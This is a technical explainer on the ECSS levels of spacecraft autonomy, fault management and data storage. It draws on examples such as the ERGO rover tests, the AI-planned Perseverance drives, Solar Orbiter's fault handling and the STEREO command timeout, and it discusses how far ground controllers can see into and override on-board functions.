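ERGO's planner, Stellar, starts from the current state and adds actions until it reaches a state that meets the goals. It chooses which actions to try first by solving a simplified problem that ignores quantities such as battery charge and assumes that no action undoes another's effect. For the harbour satellite, the simplified problem would allow both pictures even at 52% charge, but the full search tracks charge and would reject that plan. The arm's own software supplies figures such as the energy needed for a movement, which keeps Stellar's main model small.

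A second component, GODA, searches the rover's images for interesting features, such as an unusual rock. If it finds one, it can create a goal to take a closer picture and pass that goal to Stellar. The ECSS definition of E4 doesn't specify where goals come from, so it covers both a spacecraft that only pursues goals from the ground and one that adds its own, though the second leaves much more to the software.

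#### The laboratory test

*Testing Autonomous Robots* (Ocón, Colmenero and colleagues, 2019) reports on two sets of tests. The "orbital" tests took place in a laboratory, where a robot arm replaced modules on a mock-up of a damaged satellite. In early trials the planner sometimes took too long to find a valid plan, so the engineers changed how it represented the problem. In the final test, the ERGO system ran for 45 minutes, including 2 minutes of planning, and the arm made 12 pick-ups and 12 placements. ERGO also replanned around a faulty module and lowered its autonomy level when no plan was possible.

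#### Ten goals in Morocco

The second set took place in the Moroccan desert with SherpaTT, a four-wheeled rover weighing about 150 kilograms. The system ran for 9 hours 39 minutes. At E4 it achieved 10 goals, or 41% of the total, which implies about 24 goals. The published figures don't separate the goals from people from those that GODA added, or give the reason for each failure, so it is unclear whether the planner failed at feasible goals or dropped ones that were impossible or mistaken.

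Ocón and colleagues identify some weaknesses. Stellar's plans worked but weren't the best available. When it couldn't find a plan, the system discarded goals by a rule they considered poor. False alarms made up 11.7% of GODA's goals when it had to be at least 80% confident of a detection, and 27.2% when it had to be at least 60% confident. A lower threshold should catch more of the interesting rocks, but each false alarm can trigger another round of planning, and Ocón and colleagues warn that constant replanning could delay the rover for long periods.

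Stellar took 9.07 seconds on average to make a plan, with a reported spread of 9.65 seconds, which suggests that some plans took considerably longer. Such a delay hardly matters for a rover that can stop and wait, but a satellite that detects cloud 30 seconds before it reaches the harbour has much less time to spare.

#### Was the long drive E4?

The best-known result is the rover's long drive, which ERGO's website describes as a "fully autonomous (goal oriented)" traverse of 1.4 kilometres in 8 hours, or about 5 centimetres per second. The 2019 paper gives the distance as 1.3 kilometres in one place and 1.4 in another. More importantly, it says that the ground sent up an on-board procedure for a long traverse in this test, and its own list of levels places on-board procedures at E3.

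The rover chose its own path and avoided obstacles, so the drive is good evidence of autonomous navigation over rough ground. It is weaker evidence of E4, because following a path to one destination doesn't require a planner to choose between goals or sequence different activities. The ten goals are a better test of that ability, although their success rate sounds less impressive than the drive.

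### Flights before the European experiments

NASA had flown on-board planners before ECSS published its levels in 2005. Remote Agent planned and carried out activities on the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in May 1999. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on the Earth Observing-1 satellite analysed images on board to find events such as volcanic eruptions, then changed the satellite's plan to observe them again. It began as an experiment in 2003, and NASA later used it for everyday operations until the satellite was retired in 2017.

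NASA didn't grade either system on the ECSS scale, but both fit the definition of E4 because they replanned on board to meet goals. Earth Observing-1 is the stronger evidence that E4 works in practice, because years of routine operation expose a planner to many more situations than a test lasting a few days.

### OPS-SAT and the flights of 2025 and 2026

In *Goal-Oriented Onboard Autonomous Operations* (2020), Silva, Guerreiro and colleagues say the two NASA systems inspired their experiment on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite. Their software has an image classifier that finds areas of interest, a planner that turns users' goals into schedules, and an executive that carries out those schedules. They call the experiment the first attempt to use artificial intelligence for on-board autonomy on a flying ESA mission.

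The paper's abstract mentions first results from an in-flight demonstration but gives no figures for the goals achieved or the time spent planning. It is good evidence that the complete loop ran in an orbital experiment, but it can't be used to compare the planner's performance with ERGO's.

ESA also planned to test the approach on GOMX-5, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. One experiment would turn events detected on board into goals, and another would reschedule the mission to meet a list of goals. Walker (2021), in *ESA Technology CubeSats*, presents "Level 4 Autonomy" as a general aim for ESA's small satellites but doesn't assign GOMX-5 a level. Launch was then due in the third quarter of 2022. These plans don't establish that the satellite carried out either experiment.

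*In-Orbit Experimental Validation of Autonomous Operations* (Cardenio, Maderna and colleagues, 2026) describes orbital_OLIVER, AIKO's software for autonomous operations, which was flying on the AIX mission in May 2026. The software includes goal-driven planning, but the flight experiments listed in the paper concern handling application faults, controlled restarts, switching between operating modes and adapting to new mission information. A satellite needs all of these to work at E4, though it could do each of them without making a plan from a goal.

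*Onboard Planning and Scheduling for Autonomous Satellite Operations Towards Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Maderna and Morgese, 2026) gives more detail about the planner, which chooses between image requests within battery and memory limits. Onboard image analysis can also add requests, for example to look again at a fire. The complete design fits E4, though neither AIKO paper gives an ECSS level. AIKO tested only parts of the system in orbit between 2023 and 2026 and expects to demonstrate the complete agent in 2027.

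ESA's next step is also still being planned. The roadmap in ESA's *Intelligent System Initiative* begins with a study in 2024 and leads to an in-orbit experiment with more autonomous satellites. ESA intended to start procurement for the experiment by the beginning of 2025.

### Why the AI-planned drives on Mars were not E4

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover made two drives in December 2025 along routes planned by a generative AI model. JPL engineers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse the same images and data that human route planners rely on, including orbital images and slope measurements. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

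The engineers ran the resulting drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

JPL doesn't use the ECSS scale, but under the ECSS definitions the route planning belongs at E2, because the plan was finished on the ground before the rover received it. ECSS counts computer systems on Earth as part of the ground segment, so a route planned by Claude is as "ground-defined" as one planned by a human driver.

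The rover made some decisions of its own. ScienceAlert reports that its auto-navigation system took over from the waypoints, processing images and planning while the rover was moving. Perseverance can also do this with waypoints from a person, so the use of Claude on Earth didn't raise the rover's autonomy level.

The E level depends on where a decision is made, not on what makes it. If engineers installed a similar AI model on the rover and told it to reach a distant ridge and photograph the rocks there, the operation would be E4. Remote Agent fits E4 with software from the 1990s because its planner was on the spacecraft. So the level also doesn't indicate how much a person contributed to a plan. An E2 mission can carry out a plan made almost entirely by a machine on Earth.

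### What a buyer has to specify

The ECSS requirements for schedules, control procedures and event-action rules don't cover a planner, so a customer who only writes "E4" into a contract leaves most of the design open. The general rules on autonomy still apply. For example, the ground must be able to disable the planner, and the spacecraft must avoid or recover from conflicts between the planner and other autonomous functions.

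Some of the detailed requirements are poorly suited to an on-board planner. ECSS defines the on-board schedule as a store for telecommands "loaded in advance from the ground", and it treats the ground as the source of every command the schedule releases. If a planner adds its own commands to this schedule, the telemetry may wrongly attribute them to ground controllers. The buyer can prevent this by requiring the planner to label its commands as its own.

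The experience with ERGO and the other systems suggests several more points for the contract:

- Which goals may the spacecraft accept, how do their priorities compare, and may the on-board software add new ones?
- Which commands may the planner use? A mission might allow it to operate the camera but not the thrusters.
- Who maintains the model, and how does the ground test a change before sending it up?
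- How long may planning take, and what does the spacecraft do in the meantime? ECSS requires a predictable maximum duration for on-board reconfigurations but sets no such limit for planning.
- Does the plan only have to stay within the limits, or does it also have to come close to the best possible result?
- What triggers replanning, and how often may it happen? Without a limit, a series of false alarms could stall the mission, as ERGO's developers feared.
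- If the spacecraft can't achieve every goal, which ones does it drop, and when does it return to a lower level?
- What must it report about a new plan, including the reason for dropping a goal?

The buyer also has to decide how to test the planner before accepting the spacecraft. *Autonomy in Space Systems*, from ADE, the project that followed ERGO, explains that operators on the ground can't predict exactly which commands a goal will produce, because they don't know in advance what conditions the robot will meet. The buyer therefore can't test every possible sequence.

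One alternative is to require a minimum success rate across a large set of simulated missions, including some with faults and bad weather. Another is to check each plan mathematically before the spacecraft carries it out, as Orlandini and colleagues did for GOAC's rover. Both methods can miss errors in the model, so the contract should also require tests on real equipment. ERGO's engineers were still fixing problems integrating its components when they reached the desert.

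## How were the fault levels F1 and F2 defined, and what replaced them in 2025?

ECSS used F1 and F2 to grade how a spacecraft responded to an on-board failure. At F1 the spacecraft protected itself and waited for instructions from the ground, and at F2 it also resumed normal operations. ECSS dropped both labels in 2025 but expanded its fault-management clauses from 37 requirements to 61.

Both versions of the standard are based on failure detection, isolation and recovery, or FDIR. Detection means noticing and reporting a failure. Isolation means cutting off the faulty unit so that it can't damage anything else. Recovery means restoring the lost function, often by switching to a spare. A design is fail-safe if a failure sends it into a protected state, and fail-operational if it keeps working after the failure. A spacecraft can be fail-operational for one fault and fail-safe for another.

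### From the failed unit up to the ground

FDIR works as a hierarchy. ECSS requires a spacecraft to handle each failure at the lowest level that can, and to pass anything that level can't handle to the next one up. The ground is the top level, and each mission decides how many levels there are below it.

Low-level fixes are quick and disturb little else. If a message on the data bus goes missing, the software can request it again. In 2008, ECSS also recommended that FDIR should not be "overly cautious", so a fault in one instrument shouldn't shut down the whole payload.

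Suppose the harbour satellite has two star trackers, which are cameras that determine its orientation from the positions of the stars. Tracker A is in use, and tracker B is a spare that is switched off. The satellite also has gyroscopes, which measure how fast it turns, and a Sun sensor. At 09:30, during the gap in contact, tracker A develops a fault that makes its readings wrong by ten degrees. The times in this example are invented.

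| Time | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:30:00 | Tracker A | Its self-test finds nothing wrong. |
| 09:30:03 | Attitude software | The Sun sensor has disagreed with tracker A three times in a row. The software stores an anomaly report. |
| 09:30:05 | Attitude software | It requests a fresh reading, which is also wrong. |
| 09:30:10 | Attitude software | It restarts tracker A, without success. |
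| 09:30:40 | Central software | It switches tracker A off, marks it as failed and switches tracker B on. |
| 09:31:40 | Central software | Tracker B has recognised the stars, so the satellite knows its orientation again. |
| 10:40:00 | Ground | Controllers read the stored reports. |

The gyroscopes hold the satellite steady in the meantime. If tracker B also fails, no spare is left, so the central software puts the satellite into safe mode.

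The Sun sensor is included because ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of the normal control functions. If the software checked tracker A only against an orientation calculated from tracker A's own data, the two would always agree. The check requires three disagreements because a 2025 rule forbids FDIR from acting on a single reading.

In 2008, ECSS required an independent fallback in case the fault-handling software itself failed. One example was a watchdog, a device on a separate unit that steps in when the software stops responding. The general FDIR requirements of 2025 no longer include this fallback.

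### The same fault at F1 and F2

In 2008, ECSS applied 31 requirements at F1 and added six more at F2. One of the six required the failed function to be restored within a time limit chosen by the mission, and another required the spacecraft to resume producing data without help from the ground.

At F1, the harbour satellite isolates tracker A, switches off its camera, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits. It misses the harbour at 10:05. The controllers learn of the failure at 10:40, but the contact lasts only ten minutes. If they can't be sure of the cause by then, they can't restart the mission until the next contact, at 12:20, and the satellite loses almost three hours of work.

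At F2, the satellite has tracker B running by 09:31:40. It checks that nothing else is wrong, carries on with its schedule and photographs the harbour on time. At 10:40 the controllers find out that the satellite has no spare tracker.

Resuming is harder if the fault occurs in the middle of an operation. ECSS suggested suspending the schedule during a recovery to avoid conflicts. If tracker A fails at 10:02:30 and the recovery again takes 100 seconds, the satellite misses the command to turn towards the harbour and then records with the camera facing the wrong way. An F2 satellite therefore has to check whether the rest of its plan is still valid, and ECSS let the mission decide how.

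#### Waiting for people or trusting the software

Under F1 the mission loses time, and under F2 it depends on the spacecraft's own diagnosis. Suppose tracker A is healthy and the Sun sensor is faulty. The software has two conflicting readings, which aren't enough to show which instrument is wrong. If its programmers assumed the tracker would be at fault, the software marks tracker A as failed, does the same to tracker B when that also disagrees with the Sun sensor, and enters safe mode. A controller who compared the two trackers would quickly suspect the Sun sensor. The software could make the same comparison, but only if someone had anticipated this case and programmed it.

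A wrong diagnosis can also destroy the spare. If a fault in the power supply burned out tracker A, powering tracker B from the same supply could burn it out too. A controller might have checked the supply first.

On the other hand, false alarms are much more disruptive at F1. If tracker A gives a few bad readings and then recovers, an F1 satellite may still lose three hours. An F2 satellite loses a couple of minutes, but its records list a working tracker as failed until the ground corrects them.

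The tailoring guide that ECSS published with the 2008 text shows that the two levels had different purposes. It lists the possible consequences of leaving out each requirement. These include danger to the spacecraft for three of the five requirements in the F1 clause, but are limited to degraded functions or less efficient operations for both requirements in the F2 clause.

#### Where the two levels overlapped

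The detailed requirements separated F1 and F2 less clearly than the table of levels did. ECSS counted switching to a spare as a possible isolation step, and the isolation requirements applied at both levels. An F1 satellite could therefore also switch to tracker B, but F1 didn't require it to resume its work afterwards.

F1 didn't always require the whole mission to stop. The table said the spacecraft would go into a safe state after a failure, but the F1 clause required this only if the failure threatened safety or some other hazard existed. For example, a satellite with two cameras could lose one and keep using the other.

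F2 included everything in F1, including the rule that the ground had to manage recovery from survival mode. This was then the name for the spacecraft's protected configuration. An F2 spacecraft that entered survival mode therefore had to wait for its controllers, just as an F1 spacecraft did.

### What changed in the 2025 text

| Subject | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault levels | F1 and F2 | None |
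| Autonomous recovery | Required at F2 only | Not tied to a level; has to suit the mission's needs |
| Continuing the mission | Required at F2 after a failure | Required for a minimum period, including failures "covered by fail-operational autonomy" |
| Deadline for restoring a failed function | At F2, set by the mission | None in the fault clauses |
| Staying safe without the ground | After a single failure | After failures of one or more unrelated functions |
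| Protected modes | Survival mode | Safe mode, with survival mode as a fallback |
| Return to normal operations | From survival mode, under ground control | From safe mode, under ground control |

The central recovery requirement has the same wording in both versions. A spacecraft that detects an anomaly must trigger recovery actions "consistent with the specific mission needs" without help from the ground. In 2008, ECSS applied this requirement only to F2. The 2025 revision removed the levels, so the requirement now applies to every spacecraft unless the mission removes it by tailoring. On paper, this extends autonomous recovery to missions that would previously have chosen F1.

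In practice the effect is probably smaller. ECSS introduces the fault clauses by saying that functions exist to recover from failures "in some cases", where the 2008 text said "in the case of F2". A builder could also argue that some missions need only a reliable switch to safe mode.

The requirement to continue nominal operations has a similar gap. ECSS requires the spacecraft to keep working through failures covered by fail-operational autonomy, but its definitions don't include that term, and it doesn't specify which failures must be covered. A mission that covers none would comply, so the customer has to list the failures. For the harbour satellite, the contract might require it to keep taking pictures after losing one star tracker, but allow it to enter safe mode after losing both. This is more work than writing "F2", but more precise, because "F2" didn't distinguish between the two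 cases.

#### New rules against endless switching

Several of the new requirements are meant to stop recovery software from making things worse. ECSS now requires the spacecraft to keep a record of which units are available and which have failed, and to avoid switching back and forth between a unit and its spare. At the lower FDIR levels, the spacecraft must not switch to a unit already suspected to be faulty.

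Without these rules, a fault in the Sun sensor could make the harbour satellite's software switch between trackers A and B indefinitely, without ever escalating the problem. Under the 2025 rules, the software has no permitted choices left after tracker B and must escalate. ECSS does allow a system-level step, such as a reboot, to bring a suspected unit back into use, because by that stage the suspicion itself may be wrong.

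### Safe mode and survival mode

In 2008, ECSS defined survival mode as a configuration in which the spacecraft could remain safely for a specified period without help from the ground. It mentioned "safe mode" only in passing. The 2025 text splits that definition in two, according to whether controllers can rely on the radio link.

In safe mode, the spacecraft keeps itself safe and the ground can always communicate with it. For a satellite in low orbit, "always" can only mean whenever a ground station is in view. The spacecraft enters survival mode if it can't reach safe mode. It is still safe, but contact may be intermittent or one-way, which ECSS warns can make recovery "extremely complex".

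Losing its star trackers could put a spacecraft in either mode. If the harbour satellite loses both trackers but has an antenna that works in any orientation, it can point its panels at the Sun and remain in safe mode. A probe far from Earth may need a tracker to aim a narrow radio beam. Without one, it goes into survival mode, perhaps turning slowly so that its antenna sweeps past the Earth from time to time. ECSS gives the example of a solar flare, which can prevent star trackers from working normally.

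Once a solar flare has passed, the spacecraft may be able to leave survival mode without help from the ground. ECSS requires it to support an automatic transition to safe mode and to keep attempting it unless the ground has disabled this.

Only the ground may start the return from safe mode to normal operations, and it must first isolate any unit that has failed or might have. The spacecraft then completes the transition without further help. The 2024 review draft was less clear about this. ECSS wrote there that the spacecraft would "autonomously transition" back when the ground triggered it, and replaced that phrase in the final version.

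ECSS doesn't explain why the ground has to be involved. A likely reason is that a spacecraft in safe mode has either run out of ways to fix the fault itself or met one too serious for it to fix. If it resumed work with the cause still present, the same fault could recur, leaving fewer spares each time.

Other rules try to make safe mode dependable when little else is:

- The spacecraft must be able to reach it from any starting condition.
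- It may not rely on leftover values from the previous mode, which could be wrong. It may use some deliberately saved data, such as the Earth's predicted position.
- Once the transition has begun, nothing may interrupt it except high-priority commands that go straight to the hardware.
- Entry is on by default, and the spacecraft needs protection against someone switching it off by accident, for example by requiring two separate commands.

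The spacecraft must enter a safe state if any hazard affects its health or its mission, but it may enter safe mode only if the problem affects a critical function of the whole system. These rules are compatible because ECSS applies "safe state" to a single subsystem or payload as well as to the whole spacecraft. For example, an overheating camera can go into its safe state, switched off, while the satellite keeps operating.

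ECSS is less clear about which missions need a survival mode. Under one requirement, any spacecraft that can't reach safe mode must enter survival mode. Another requires a survival mode only if safe mode can't guarantee a minimum telemetry rate, a situation ECSS associates with deep space. A customer buying a satellite for low Earth orbit would do well to specify in the contract whether the satellite needs one.

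### Missions that can't simply stop

A spacecraft can safely wait for the ground to deal with a fault only if it can survive until the ground responds. ESA's Solar Orbiter, launched in February 2020, can come within 0.28 astronomical units of the Sun (28% of the Earth's average distance), where sunlight is about 13 times as strong as at Earth. It survives by keeping a heat shield between itself and the Sun.

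Solar Orbiter's designers therefore set strict limits on how far it may tilt after a failure near its closest approach to the Sun. It may never point more than 6.5 degrees away from the Sun, and any tilt of 2.3 degrees or more may last no longer than 50 seconds. *Solar Orbiter AOCS* (2011), an early set of design slides, gave the limit as 6.5 degrees in 20 seconds and listed "complex FDIR" among the key points of the attitude control system. A radio signal from the spacecraft takes roughly 6 to 11 minutes to reach Earth at that point in its orbit, so the heat could damage it before anyone knew there was a problem.

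The pointing therefore has to be fail-operational, even if the scientific work stops. Solar Orbiter has five FDIR levels:

1. A unit corrects its own fault.
2. The central software reconfigures a subsystem or switches to a spare unit.
3. An alarm from the central software makes a separate module restart the main processor, or switch to the spare processor and put the spacecraft into survival mode.
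4. An alarm from the hardware makes the same module switch processors and enter survival mode, without relying on the central software.
5. The ground takes over.

Solar Orbiter can also keep its fine pointing for up to 24 hours without its star trackers, which protects its observations during solar flares. After a more serious failure, it first enters survival mode and then moves up to safe mode, the highest state it can reach on its own. By the 2008 definitions, neither level describes the whole spacecraft, because it behaves like an F2 spacecraft when its star trackers are unavailable and like an F1 spacecraft after a fault that sends it into survival mode.

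A probe entering orbit around another planet has to fire its engine at the right time to slow down. If it stops the engine and waits for instructions, it may fly past the planet. Under the 2025 ECSS text, no nominal operation, even a critical one, may require the ground to inhibit safe mode, so disabling safe mode can't be the standard way to keep a minor fault from interrupting the burn. The builder has to make the burn itself tolerate faults, for example by having a spare computer ready to take over.

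Two spacecraft flying close together can't just stop either, because they may drift into each other, so the safe response is to move away. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) gives the example of the Earth Return Orbiter, designed to catch a container of rock samples in orbit around Mars. One on-board computer detects the failure, but the designers preferred the second computer to carry out the avoidance manoeuvre because it can react faster in some situations. On Proba-3, a pair of small ESA satellites that fly in formation, one satellite starts the manoeuvre and the other acts as a backup.

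### Why ECSS removed the levels

ECSS has published no reason for replacing F1 and F2. In the review draft of July 2024, the list of main changes contained only two placeholders, "Xxxxxx" and "Yyyyyyy". In the final change log, ECSS doesn't mention F1 or F2 and says only that the detailed requirements draw on the experience of European operators, on working groups and on ESA's standard requirements for operations.

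One possible explanation is that the subject was moving to another document. Rosa and colleagues describe a non-binding European handbook on FDIR, produced by ESA and industry under the name SAVOIR, and call it the first step towards an ESA standard. The handbook also varies the effort by class of mission rather than by level of autonomy. Missions in the top three of ESA's five classes should follow every step of the FDIR design process, while low-budget and educational missions may skip or merge some.

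The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. ESA slides on the handbook list agreement with the operability standard as an open topic, pending the latest version of that standard, so the handbook's editors were waiting for ECSS. ECSS also added 24 requirements on fault handling, which is unlikely if it meant to leave the subject to others.

A better guess is that the labels were too coarse. Designers choose between fail-operational and fail-safe behaviour for each fault, as they did on Solar Orbiter, and the phrase "in some cases" describes that practice better than a single grade for the whole spacecraft. The execution levels are similarly coarse, since a rover can work at E1 in the morning and E4 in the afternoon, but ECSS kept them.

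## What do the data levels store, and what can the ground still see and override?

A spacecraft at D1 stores the data its controllers need to run it. The only data ECSS lists for this level are event reports, the short messages a spacecraft generates when something noteworthy happens. A spacecraft at D2 stores all the data the mission produces, including scientific results and housekeeping telemetry.

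Grading data storage as a form of autonomy makes sense, even though storage involves no decisions, because a satellite gains little from working alone if it can't keep the results. Suppose the harbour satellite takes its picture at 10:05 and no station is in view until 10:40. With no storage, nobody ever receives the picture, and the controllers have no record of what the satellite did while out of contact. At D1, they would learn at 10:40 that the battery went low at 10:01, but they would have neither the picture nor the battery readings from the gap. At D2, they would have all of this data.

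A customer who wants only D1 has to remove or weaken several of the 2025 requirements by tailoring. In 2008, ECSS let a mission with continuous ground coverage keep only a short buffer of its latest event-driven and requested packets. ECSS now requires enough storage for all engineering telemetry and the mission products over the period in which the spacecraft works alone.

### Sizing a store for 30 days

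A probe might have to work alone for 30 days, enough for a 20-day solar conjunction plus a 10-day allowance. The storage it needs, in bytes, is its average data rate in bits per second multiplied by 2,592,000 seconds and divided by eight. The rates below are invented but plausible.

| Data | Average rate | Per day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering telemetry | 10 kbit/s | 108 MB | 3.24 GB |
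| Science data | 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB | 324 GB |

The science rate has to be an average over the whole period, so a camera that produces 100 Mbit/s for 1% of the time also averages 1 Mbit/s. The totals are minimums because they leave no margin for failed memory or packets that the spacecraft stores twice.

A designer might treat science data and engineering telemetry separately because science data is a hundred times larger and determines the size of the recorder. A month of engineering telemetry takes about as much memory as a feature film, so there is seldom a good reason to limit how much is stored.

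ECSS is not entirely consistent about storing science data. A note to the requirement on working without the ground describes that period as independent of the storage capacity for science data, but the next requirement is for the spacecraft to store its mission products for the same period. A project should settle in the contract whether working for 30 days without the ground requires 324 GB of storage or less.

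### Getting the data back

Once contact returns, the link limits how fast the stored data can reach the ground. If the probe can send 2 Mbit/s continuously, the engineering telemetry takes 3.6 hours. The science data takes about another month, because new data from the instruments, at 1 Mbit/s, takes up half the link.

ECSS requires that the ground be able to prioritise parallel retrievals from different stores, and that the spacecraft keep recording while it sends. In normal operations, every ground contact must also be long and fast enough to bring down all the engineering telemetry stored since the previous one. The 2008 text instead required each mission to set maximum retrieval delays, which could be shorter for anomaly reports than for routine status.

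A store can also fill up. If it holds 30 days of data and the silence lasts 40, a circular store overwrites the first ten days, which may include the start of the problem, while a linear store stops recording and loses the last ten. ECSS requires the spacecraft to be able to put important packets in a second store, which reduces the risk of losing them.

Stored data is most valuable after a failure, when the computer managing the store is also most likely to restart. ECSS therefore requires stored packets to survive a cold restart and a change to safe mode. The ground must be able to retrieve them afterwards with its ordinary commands, and the storage must keep working without help. These requirements do not apply if the memory itself fails or power is lost completely. The on-board software must also save what engineers call a death report, with data for investigating a reset, and a boot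 report, with the results of the start-up self-test.

#### The critical event log

In safe mode, a distant spacecraft may be able to send data only very slowly. At 500 bits per second, the 3.24 GB of engineering telemetry would take 600 days to send, while a one-megabit log would take 33 minutes.

This is the purpose of the critical event log, which the ground must be able to retrieve in safe or survival mode within a time the mission sets. ECSS doesn't define what belongs in the log. The 2008 text was clearer about its forerunner, the "anomaly log", which held every event-driven or requested packet that reported an anomaly, such as an automatic switch-off or a failed command. ISO's 2002 draft instead has a table of spacecraft health data that freezes when the spacecraft detects a failure. A buyer could ask for both, since a log shows the sequence of events and a frozen table shows the state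 of the whole spacecraft at one moment.

### What the controllers can see

Stored data helps controllers only if the spacecraft recorded the information they need. The reporting requirements apply at every level from E1 to E4.

The broadest requirement is that engineering telemetry must show the spacecraft's status independently of earlier telemetry, past commands and on-board actions. If the harbour satellite has switched to its spare star tracker during a gap, the controllers must be able to see at 10:40 which tracker is on without working through everything since 09:10. For the same reason, ECSS forbids telemetry that gives only the change in a value. The state of every mission-critical function must be observable through at least two independent measurements, so that one faulty sensor can't mislead the ground about it.

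The ground must be able to obtain any parameter that an autonomous function uses, including its inputs, outputs and thresholds and the internal variables of control procedures. It must also be able to change the parameters of autonomous operations by ordinary telecommand, without rewriting the software's memory. For example, controllers could read the harbour satellite's 40% battery limit and raise it to 45%. ECSS also requires protection against unintended changes to the parameters and recovery actions of the fault-management functions.

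The 2008 ECSS tailoring guide explained that without access to the inputs and outputs of automatic functions, a mission would lose control of the spacecraft when those functions fail. Controllers may need to give a faulty function a different threshold, or take its output and complete the task manually.

An anomaly report must identify the anomaly, its time and the data that led to its detection. A successful action now needs only an entry in the housekeeping telemetry. According to the 2008 guide, if each event-triggered action does not get a separate report, the ground may not notice that an on-board action has taken place and may interfere with it by mistake.

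If an E4 planner drops the harbour and keeps the dam, its inputs (the cloud estimate and the battery charge) and its output (the new plan) must be available, but the requirements don't oblige it to report which plans it rejected or why. An engineer can work that out when there are two goals, but with twenty goals and over a million possible selections, they would probably have to run the same planner on the ground with the same inputs.

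### From "override" to "enable and disable"

In 2008, ECSS required that the ground "be capable of overriding any on-board autonomous function". In 2025, it replaced this with a requirement that the ground be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually, "whether routine or fault management".

The 2008 text already required an on/off command for every fault-handling function except passive hardware such as fuses. If a function used several inputs, each input needed its own on/off command. The tailoring guide warned that without such commands, a failed on-board mechanism could cause the loss of the mission. The revision extended the on/off rule to routine functions and dropped the general power to override.

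In nominal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground enables it again. For example, if controllers switch off a faulty battery rule while the satellite is charging, the rule must stay off when the satellite changes to imaging. The ground must also be able to enable or disable functions separately for nominal modes and for safe or survival mode. Disabling the rule for normal operations may therefore leave it active in safe mode, so controllers need to check both settings.

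#### Is the new wording narrower?

ECSS has never defined "override". It could just mean switching a function off, in which case little has changed. The sentence about fuses supports this reading, because it calls them functions that "cannot be overridden" while explaining why they have no on/off command.

But "override" can also mean that the ground's instruction prevails while the function is still running. ISO's 2002 draft separates the two powers, with one requirement for enabling, inhibiting and commanding autonomous functions and another for overriding automatic ones. If "override" has this second meaning, the new wording is narrower.

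Suppose, for example, that the controllers switch a heater on by hand while its automatic temperature control is enabled. The temperature is already high enough, so the automatic control switches the heater off a few seconds later. Under the 2008 text, a buyer could argue that the ground's command had to take priority. Under the 2025 text, the controllers disable the automatic control before switching the heater on. The heater then stays on, but the controllers become responsible for making sure that nothing overheats.

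Disabling an E4 planner is more disruptive, because controllers who object to one picture would also stop the planner's work on all the others. Changing the priority of a goal would be less disruptive, provided the builder makes priorities adjustable in the same way as other parameters.

Elsewhere in the 2025 text, ECSS gives the ground several powers that come close to an override in the stronger sense:

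- It can command every on-board device individually, including thrusters or wheels that the attitude control software isn't using.
- It can replace certain values that the attitude software calculates, such as the drift of a gyroscope. The ground's value stays in force until the ground hands the calculation back.
- It can reverse the choice between a main unit and its spare, and correct the record of which units have failed.
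- It can force a change of mode that the spacecraft is designed to refuse. ECSS expects this only in exceptional cases, such as shutting a spacecraft down at the end of its life, and the requirements on safety no longer hold once the ground does it.

The revision therefore removes little of the ground's power to override attitude control and the choice of equipment, because specific powers are still listed for both. It removes more of the ground's power over a planner, which has no such list. A customer who wants a direct command to take precedence over a running planner should add that requirement.

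### Commands that need two steps

ECSS also protects the mission against mistaken commands from the ground. ECSS calls a function mission-critical if executing it wrongly or at the wrong time can permanently degrade the mission. Such a function needs at least two separate commands, typically one to arm it and one to execute it. The usual example is a pyrotechnic device, a small explosive charge that releases a part such as an antenna or a cover. Firing it can't be undone, but a "fire" command sent by mistake has no effect unless controllers have already sent "arm".

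The same principle applies to loading a critical value into a hardware register. The new value takes effect only on a separate command, so controllers can read it back and check it first. In 2008, ECSS required a similar pause for nearly all potentially critical configuration changes, but the 2025 configuration requirements no longer include it.

ISO's 2002 draft grades commands more finely, in four classes.

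| Class | Effect if sent at the wrong time | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A, "forbidden" | Irreversible damage; the command exists only for unforeseen emergencies | As for B, and the project leaves the command out of its databases or marks it clearly |
| B, "critical" | Irreversible loss or damage for the mission | Two steps, a second route to the equipment and an on-board check that the situation is right |
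| C, "vital" | Temporary loss of the mission | A separate execute step for register values |
| D | Anything less serious | None specific to the class |

The ECSS idea of a mission-critical function covers roughly classes A and B. The on-board check is the most useful part of the ISO scheme, because two steps alone can't ensure that the timing is right. A controller who wrongly believes the spacecraft has reached orbit will arm the device and fire it.

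The two-step rule also doesn't require a person to send either command, because ECSS allows a stored schedule or a control procedure to carry out critical commands. A badly written procedure could therefore send both "arm" and "fire" within a second. The rule protects against a stray or accidental command, but gives much less protection against software that consistently acts on a wrong result. A mission that wants a human decision before firing could leave the device unarmed and prevent its on-board software from sending the arming command.

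### When no command arrives

All these powers depend on the spacecraft receiving commands from the ground. If its receiver fails or its antenna points the wrong way, it can't receive the command that would fix the problem. Under requirement 5.9.3f of the 2025 revision, the spacecraft must start a recovery by itself if no telecommand arrives within a set period. ECSS suggests reconfiguring the radio equipment or recovering the whole system. The 2008 requirements for the radio system had no equivalent.

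The mission chooses the period, which the standard calls <NO_TC_TIMEOUT>, and the ground must be able to change it in flight. If the period is too long, a spacecraft with a failed receiver waits for weeks before trying its spare. If it is shorter than a planned silence, the spacecraft treats the silence as a fault and interrupts its work. A probe with a three-day timer would start a recovery about ten times during a 30-day autonomy period.

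NASA had almost the same problem with STEREO, a pair of probes that observe the Sun from opposite sides. The designers had planned for daily contact and built in a hardware timer that restarted each spacecraft after about 72 hours without a command. According to SpaceRef, the restart was meant to clear any fault that blocked commands. But both probes were due to pass behind the Sun in 2015, and *Saving NASA's STEREO-B* (2015) reports that nobody could change the timer.

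The dates NASA (2015) gives for the two passages imply a silence of 105 days for one probe and 60 days for the other, or about 35 and 20 restarts. According to NASA's slides, STEREO "was not designed for this". Engineers rehearsed the procedure successfully on the first probe in July 2014. In late September they stopped sending commands to the second, STEREO-B. Its timer restarted it on schedule after 72 hours and 20 minutes, and the engineers then lost contact. They didn't pick up its signal again until 21 August 2016, according to SpaceNews' *STEREO spacecraft*.

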